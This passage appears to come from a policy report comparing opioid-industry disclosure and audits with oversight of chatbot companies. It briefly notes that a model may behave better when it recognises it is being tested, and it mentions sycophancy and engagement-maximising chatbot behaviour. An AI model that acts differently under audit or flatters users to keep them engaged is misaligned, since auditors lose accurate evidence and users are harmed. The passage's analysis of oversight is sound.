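| Access | What the auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Every A/B test, including abandoned ones | The company shows only the tests in which it chose the better version |
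| Training rewards and their weights | A reward for thumbs up works as an engagement target under another name |
| Saved copies of each released product, with its instructions and filters | The auditor tests a model that users never had |
| Results from live users | The model behaves better because it recognises a test |
| Pay plans, staff messages and interviews | Staff keep the real purpose out of formal documents, as at Practice Fusion |

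The complete list of tests matters most, because it lets the auditor draw its own sample. Suppose a company ran 200 A/B tests in a year, and in 10 of them it released the more popular version although experts had judged it worse. An auditor that picked 30 tests at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10, but it might find none if the company picked the 30. With a summary of all 200, the auditor could search for every conflict between popularity and quality and read only those files in detail.

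Companies have fair reasons to withhold some material from auditors. Reward weights are trade secrets, and a leak of saved models could help a competitor or a criminal. An auditor could inspect both on the company's computers and take away only the results. Legal privilege is harder to handle, because a company could have its lawyers commission the most sensitive analyses and then claim privilege over them. The auditor could generally still examine the raw usage figures and repeat the calculations.

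The auditor's contract should also define failure in advance. One possible rule is that the company fails if it releases a version that raised use but did worse on a welfare measure chosen beforehand, unless it records a good reason unrelated to usage or revenue. Experts will disagree about which welfare measures to use, and a bad choice could block useful products. But without some such rule, the auditor could describe an engagement incentive accurately, as Purdue's reviewer had to describe its bonuses, and still have no grounds for failing the company.

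## Disclosure rules and the release of internal documents

Auditors can read a company's records, but Meta's settlement keeps the full audit reports confidential. Disclosure rules reach more people, and their effect depends on who receives the information. A user can stop using a product, a regulator can order a change, a researcher can measure an effect, and the public can sue or vote. Opioid companies eventually had to disclose some information to each of these groups, often many years late.

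### Warnings for patients and reports for regulators

Patients and doctors learned about OxyContin's risks partly from its label. In 2001 the FDA removed the label's statement that addiction was rare. Prescriptions grew by 21% that year and by less than 1% in 2002. The new label may have contributed to the slowdown, but newspapers were also covering OxyContin abuse at the time. The label also described only the drug, so doctors could not learn from it that sales representatives earned more when doctors prescribed more.

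The best evidence that reports to regulators had an effect comes from triplicate forms, which gave a state agency a copy of each prescription and discouraged both doctors and Purdue. In Texas, every OxyContin prescription produced a form. Reports that depended on a company's judgement achieved much less. Mallinckrodt, for example, reported an order only after deciding to call it suspicious.

### Payments to doctors

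The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 created Open Payments, the federal database that shows what drug companies give to named doctors. The review *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* says the database covers payments of more than $10. In Britain, only about 55% of payments appear under an individual's name. According to the review, the evidence is mixed on whether Open Payments has changed what companies pay.

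In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of this federal law. Massachusetts and Minnesota already had disclosure laws, so the federal law should have mattered less there than in neighbouring states. The number of doctors accepting meals from four large drug companies fell by about 888 a year in the average state bordering Massachusetts, relative to Massachusetts, and by 885 in the same comparison for Minnesota. Spending on meals fell too, though the drop was statistically significant only in the Minnesota comparison. Travel payments did not change significantly.

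Each of these estimates rests on two groups over eight years, which is not much data. The four companies had also been disclosing payments under legal settlements before the law took effect, so the study may understate the effect of ending complete secrecy. It also leaves out speaking and consulting fees, because the older records did not define them consistently. For opioids, those fees matter more than meals, since Purdue admitted paying two doctors speaking fees partly to induce them to prescribe. The working paper *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) found that heavier prescribers kept receiving high consulting and speaker fees after disclosure, so companies may accept publicity about a doctor who prescribes enough.

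Whether disclosure changes prescribing is also disputed. Massachusetts began requiring it in 2009, and *Let the Sunshine In* used insurance claims to study how the state's doctors prescribed afterwards. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that prescriptions for all three drug classes studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics) fell relative to neighbouring states. Chao and Larkin studied the same law in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*. In the published version, the effects began before the state had released any data, so patients could not have been reacting to the data. Some doctors had apparently changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased.

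Accounts of Chao and Larkin's work differ on how disclosure affected high prescribers, the doctors whom sales representatives visited most. The published version attributes the effects mainly to heavy prescribers of brand-name drugs. The UCLA Anderson Review, in a summary that may describe an earlier draft, reports that high prescribers did not respond to disclosure, and quotes Chao and Larkin suggesting that bans might be necessary.

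The most recent evidence is discouraging. In 2021 Open Payments began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these clinicians with doctors, whom the change did not affect, in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*. The clinicians' generic share of prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', or about two more generics in every thousand prescriptions. This small gain appears only after statistical adjustment. In the raw averages, the generic share rose less for these clinicians (2.27 points) than for doctors (2.58 points). Nadeem and colleagues concluded that the effect was not clinically significant, though they did not look separately at high prescribers or at people who received large payments.

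None of these studies is specifically about opioids, and Open Payments would have missed much of what went wrong with these drugs. The database lists payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals, so it would not have included Purdue's payments under its contract with Practice Fusion, a software company, or the bonuses that Purdue and Mallinckrodt paid their own salespeople.

### Shipment records

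The DEA has long had a much better record of where opioids went. *Fair allocation strategies for opioid settlements* describes ARCOS, a federal system to which manufacturers and distributors report their transactions in controlled drugs. The public could not see the data, so the Washington Post and the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, sued for it. In July 2019 a federal court released figures for 2006 to 2012, and figures for 2013 and 2014 followed. The Opioid Industry Documents Archive lists the case among the sources of its collections.

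The DEA already had the data, but the release let researchers trace pills to individual pharmacies. Zhang and Guth used the data to question the link between reformulated OxyContin and heroin. Negotiators also used the data to help divide settlement money among counties.

Distributors, unlike newspaper readers, can stop a suspicious order. They needed some of this information much earlier, because each could see only its own sales to a pharmacy. A 2018 law now requires the DEA to tell manufacturers and distributors how many suppliers each pharmacy uses and how much those suppliers ship to it.

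### Opening the companies' files

Internal emails and memos are harder to obtain than shipment data. In a lawsuit, a company usually hands them over under a protective order, which lets the parties read them but keeps them from the public. Lentacker (2021) explains in *The Opioid Documents* that companies typically make the return of their records a condition of settling. Lentacker, a historian, campaigned for the release of the opioid files, but his account of the incentives is persuasive. By settling on these terms, the company avoids embarrassment, the plaintiffs' lawyers earn their fees, and the judge removes a case from a crowded docket.

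Thousands of patients who took Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug made by Eli Lilly, sued the company over severe weight gain and diabetes. The parties agreed to keep about half a million documents under seal. David Egilman, an expert witness for the patients, read them and concluded that Lilly's own data contradicted what it told doctors. In December 2006 he arranged for a lawyer in Alaska to subpoena 356 of the documents, which soon reached the New York Times. The patients' lawyers sided with Lilly against him. The judge called the subpoena a sham, but eighteen months later he unsealed the 356 documents because of the public interest in them, while the rest stayed sealed.

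The opioid companies' files could easily have stayed sealed. In 2018 Dan Polster, the federal judge in charge of the combined cases, said people "aren't interested in depositions, and discovery, and trials". He had reason to hurry because towns needed money for treatment. But the state attorneys general had a precedent in the 1998 tobacco settlement, which had helped create a public library of cigarette companies' documents. In a statement published by the UCSF Industry Documents Library, they said they had rejected the opioid companies' attempts to keep the evidence sealed or take it back.

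The Opioid Industry Archive opened in March 2021. It held about 15,000 documents before it received 1.4 million from Mallinckrodt in 2022, according to Kurtzman in *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*. By February 2026 it held more than 6.6 million documents and 31 million pages, according to *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*.

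Purdue's main release will be far larger, and it is already years late. The company's 2021 bankruptcy plan included the release of some 33 million documents, according to The Week's *Purdue Pharma will release millions of previously hidden documents*. The provision lapsed when the Supreme Court rejected the plan in June 2024. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026) reports that the replacement settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, a decade after the attorneys general began their joint investigation. Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* describes a 14-member board that will oversee the release of about 100 million pages. As of early December 2026, no first batch appears to have been announced.

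Processing will take time because archivists have to remove personal information. The same library has been posting the files of Juul Labs, an e-cigarette maker, and averaged 240,000 documents a month for much of 2024, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025). At that rate, 30 million documents would take more than ten years.

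The table shows how old the material was when the archive published it. The McKinsey dates come from *New Documents Show McKinsey's Role in Opioid Epidemic* (Kurtzman, 2022), and the Insys and Endo dates come from the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

| Company | Conduct or files | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallinckrodt | The "Shhhh" message about a Florida pharmacy, September 2010 | May 2022 | Over 11 years |
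| McKinsey | Consulting files, 2004–2019 | June 2022 | 3 to 18 years |
| Insys | Early sales of its fentanyl spray, 2012–2013 | January 2023 | About 10 years |
| Endo | False claims that its opioid Opana ER deterred abuse, April 2012 to May 2013 | First batch, July 2025 | Over 12 years |
| Purdue | OxyContin's launch, 1996 | Main release still to come | At least 30 years |

Some facts came out sooner because states quoted internal documents in their complaints and researchers obtained others through freedom of information requests. But most of the files became public after opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, so their release cannot have done much to reduce prescribing.

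The internal documents changed companies' conduct mainly through the lawyers who read them under seal. Alexander and Tasker (2024), in *The Opioid Industry Documents Archive*, list the restrictions that courts placed on Mallinckrodt. One bars the company from rewarding or disciplining sales staff based on the volume of opioids they sell. The restrictions date from January 2021, sixteen months before the public could read the company's emails.

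Alexander and Tasker, who run the archive, expect it to be as successful as the tobacco library, which has led to more than 1,100 publications. Both have a stake in the archive, and Alexander has been a paid expert for opioid plaintiffs. But without it, nobody outside the litigation could check whether the lawyers had quoted the documents fairly.

### When research becomes evidence

A serious drawback of compulsory disclosure is that it gives companies a reason not to study the harm their products do, because the research can become evidence against them. The New Mexico judge could not have quoted Meta's presentation on problematic use among teenagers if Meta had never studied the subject.

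An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a company's decision to study harm. Without a study, the company expects to pay $200 million in lawsuits. A study has a 30% chance of finding harm, which would raise that to $700 million, and a 70% chance of finding none, which would lower it to $100 million. Doing the study therefore raises the expected payment to $280 million, an increase of $80 million. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a claim for failure to warn also covers dangers the company *should* have known about. But proving what a company should have known is usually harder than using its own documents to show what it knew.

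Meta's internal documents had also become public before the New Mexico case. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal internal research that included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The correction was fair, but the headline had already damaged Meta's reputation.

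In September 2025 the Washington Post described files that two current and two former Meta employees had given to Congress. According to the files, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects weeks after Haugen's leak, and its lawyers suggested that researchers route work through them to gain legal privilege, or describe findings more vaguely. One of the four employees, Jason Sattizahn, said a manager had ordered the deletion of a German teenager's statement that adults had propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta said the employees had chosen documents to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 that they collect without a parent's consent.

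The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about teenagers. Meta called the messages routine legal advice and said it had not deleted any findings.

A court filing unsealed that November concerned an older study, Project Mercury. According to the filing, Meta stopped the work after finding in 2020 that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. One employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. People who know they have quit Facebook may indeed report feeling better because they expect to, but the usual response to such a flaw is to run a better study.

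These accounts show that legal risk influenced how Meta handled research, but not that it ended the research. Meta's presentation on problematic use dates from August 2022, almost a year after Haugen's leak. However, people outside the company cannot count the studies that staff decided not to propose.

AI companies face the same choice about whether to measure harm. When OpenAI published its estimate of the share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning, journalists quickly converted it into a figure of more than a million people. A rival that had never made such an estimate would not have drawn that headline.

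### Ways to protect research

The most direct remedy is to require the research. If every large chatbot company had to measure the same outcomes, none could gain by staying ignorant. Drug law shows that timing matters. In 2013, seventeen years after OxyContin went on sale, the FDA required makers of extended-release opioids to study the risks of addiction and overdose in long-term use. A regulator would also need to specify the outcome, the minimum sample and the deadline, because a company told only to "assess wellbeing" could run a small survey that is unlikely to find anything.

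Another proposal is to protect good-faith studies from use in lawsuits. A 2005 law already does something similar for American hospitals. If a hospital sends its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, plaintiffs generally cannot obtain the analysis, though they can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records. A similar rule for chatbots could protect a study of whether a new feature increased dependence while leaving the release decision and the usage data open to the court.

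A broad privilege might have hidden Purdue's reviews of suspicious doctors, which its staff carried out one at a time. The protection should therefore depend on the company promptly giving the results to a regulator. A company that finds harm and carries on anyway should lose the protection.

Retention rules would stop a company from deleting evidence. An American company generally doesn't have to preserve records until it expects a lawsuit, and by then it may have legally discarded many of them. The gaps in the opioid record suggest that AI companies should keep A/B test results, reward weights and release decisions for at least ten years. The case for keeping summary results is much stronger than the case for keeping users' conversations, because summaries take up little space and reveal nothing about any one person. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT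 logs that it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users.

Whistleblower protection matters because companies choose what to include in their formal disclosures. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update left out the return rate and the Slack channel on sycophancy, and the public learned of both from employees. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, protects employees who report certain dangers, but it is poorly suited to this kind of warning. It mainly covers staff who work on critical safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that slowly made 10,000 people more dependent would not meet that definition. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck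 Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader and would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health.

### What AI companies have to disclose

The rules that apply to chatbots were mostly written to address other problems, chiefly suicide, deception about whether the user is talking to a person, and large-scale catastrophe. The table includes one bill, the GUARD Act, in the version Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025.

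| Rule | Main disclosures | Who receives them | Would they show a volume incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | That the chatbot is artificial; its suicide protocol; from July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals | Users, the public and the state | No |
| New York's companion law | That the chatbot is not human, repeated every three hours | Users | No |
| California SB 53 | Plans for catastrophic risks; critical safety incidents | The public and the state | No |
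| EU AI Act | That the user is talking to an AI; technical documents about the model | Users; regulators on request | Partly |
| EU Digital Services Act, for designated services | Risk assessments; internal data | Regulators, approved researchers and, in part, the public | Probably |
| Federal Trade Commission orders of 2025 | How companies make money from engagement and test for harm | The Commission | Yes |
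| GUARD Act (bill) | That the chatbot is not human, repeated every 30 minutes | Users | No |

The most relevant questions came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they make money from user engagement, how they develop their characters, and how they measure harm before and after release. Truthful answers should reveal an incentive to increase use. But this was a one-time inquiry, not an annual requirement, and the FTC did not include Anthropic. The answers are also largely confidential unless the FTC publishes a report. It sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024, a pace that would put a chatbot report in 2029.

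A less noticed provision of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to keep technical documents stating, among other things, what the model is designed to optimise for, and to supply them to the European Commission on request. These documents should show whether a model was rewarded for thumbs-up ratings. They might not show that managers choose between finished models by how often users return, because that is a product decision made after training.

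The Digital Services Act could fill that gap. The Commission's 2025 data access rules mention A/B test results among the data that approved researchers can request. A company can resist a request on grounds of trade secrecy or security, and the procedure covers only designated services.

The American state laws are useful, but mostly for other purposes. Reminding a user every three hours that a chatbot is not human may help someone who has begun to doubt this, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot keeps asking her questions. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a rise in compulsive use is not one of the incidents it lists.

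SB 243's yearly count of crisis referrals is hard to interpret for the same reason as counts of suspicious opioid orders. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have more distressed users than one that reports 10,000, or it may just have more users or a more sensitive detector. A chatbot that keeps distressed people talking for longer also has more chances to refer them, so a harmful design could raise the count and make the company seem diligent. The count would be more informative if companies also reported the number of users, the detector's error rate and the share of people who were already in distress when they arrived.

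Early drafts of SB 243 more directly addressed companies' incentive to increase use. They would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, and to report how often a chatbot was the first to bring up suicide. Legislators removed these provisions before the bill passed. To comply with the reporting requirement, a company would have had to search its own conversations for its chatbot's bad behaviour. Purdue did not begin a comparable search of its prescription data until 2002.
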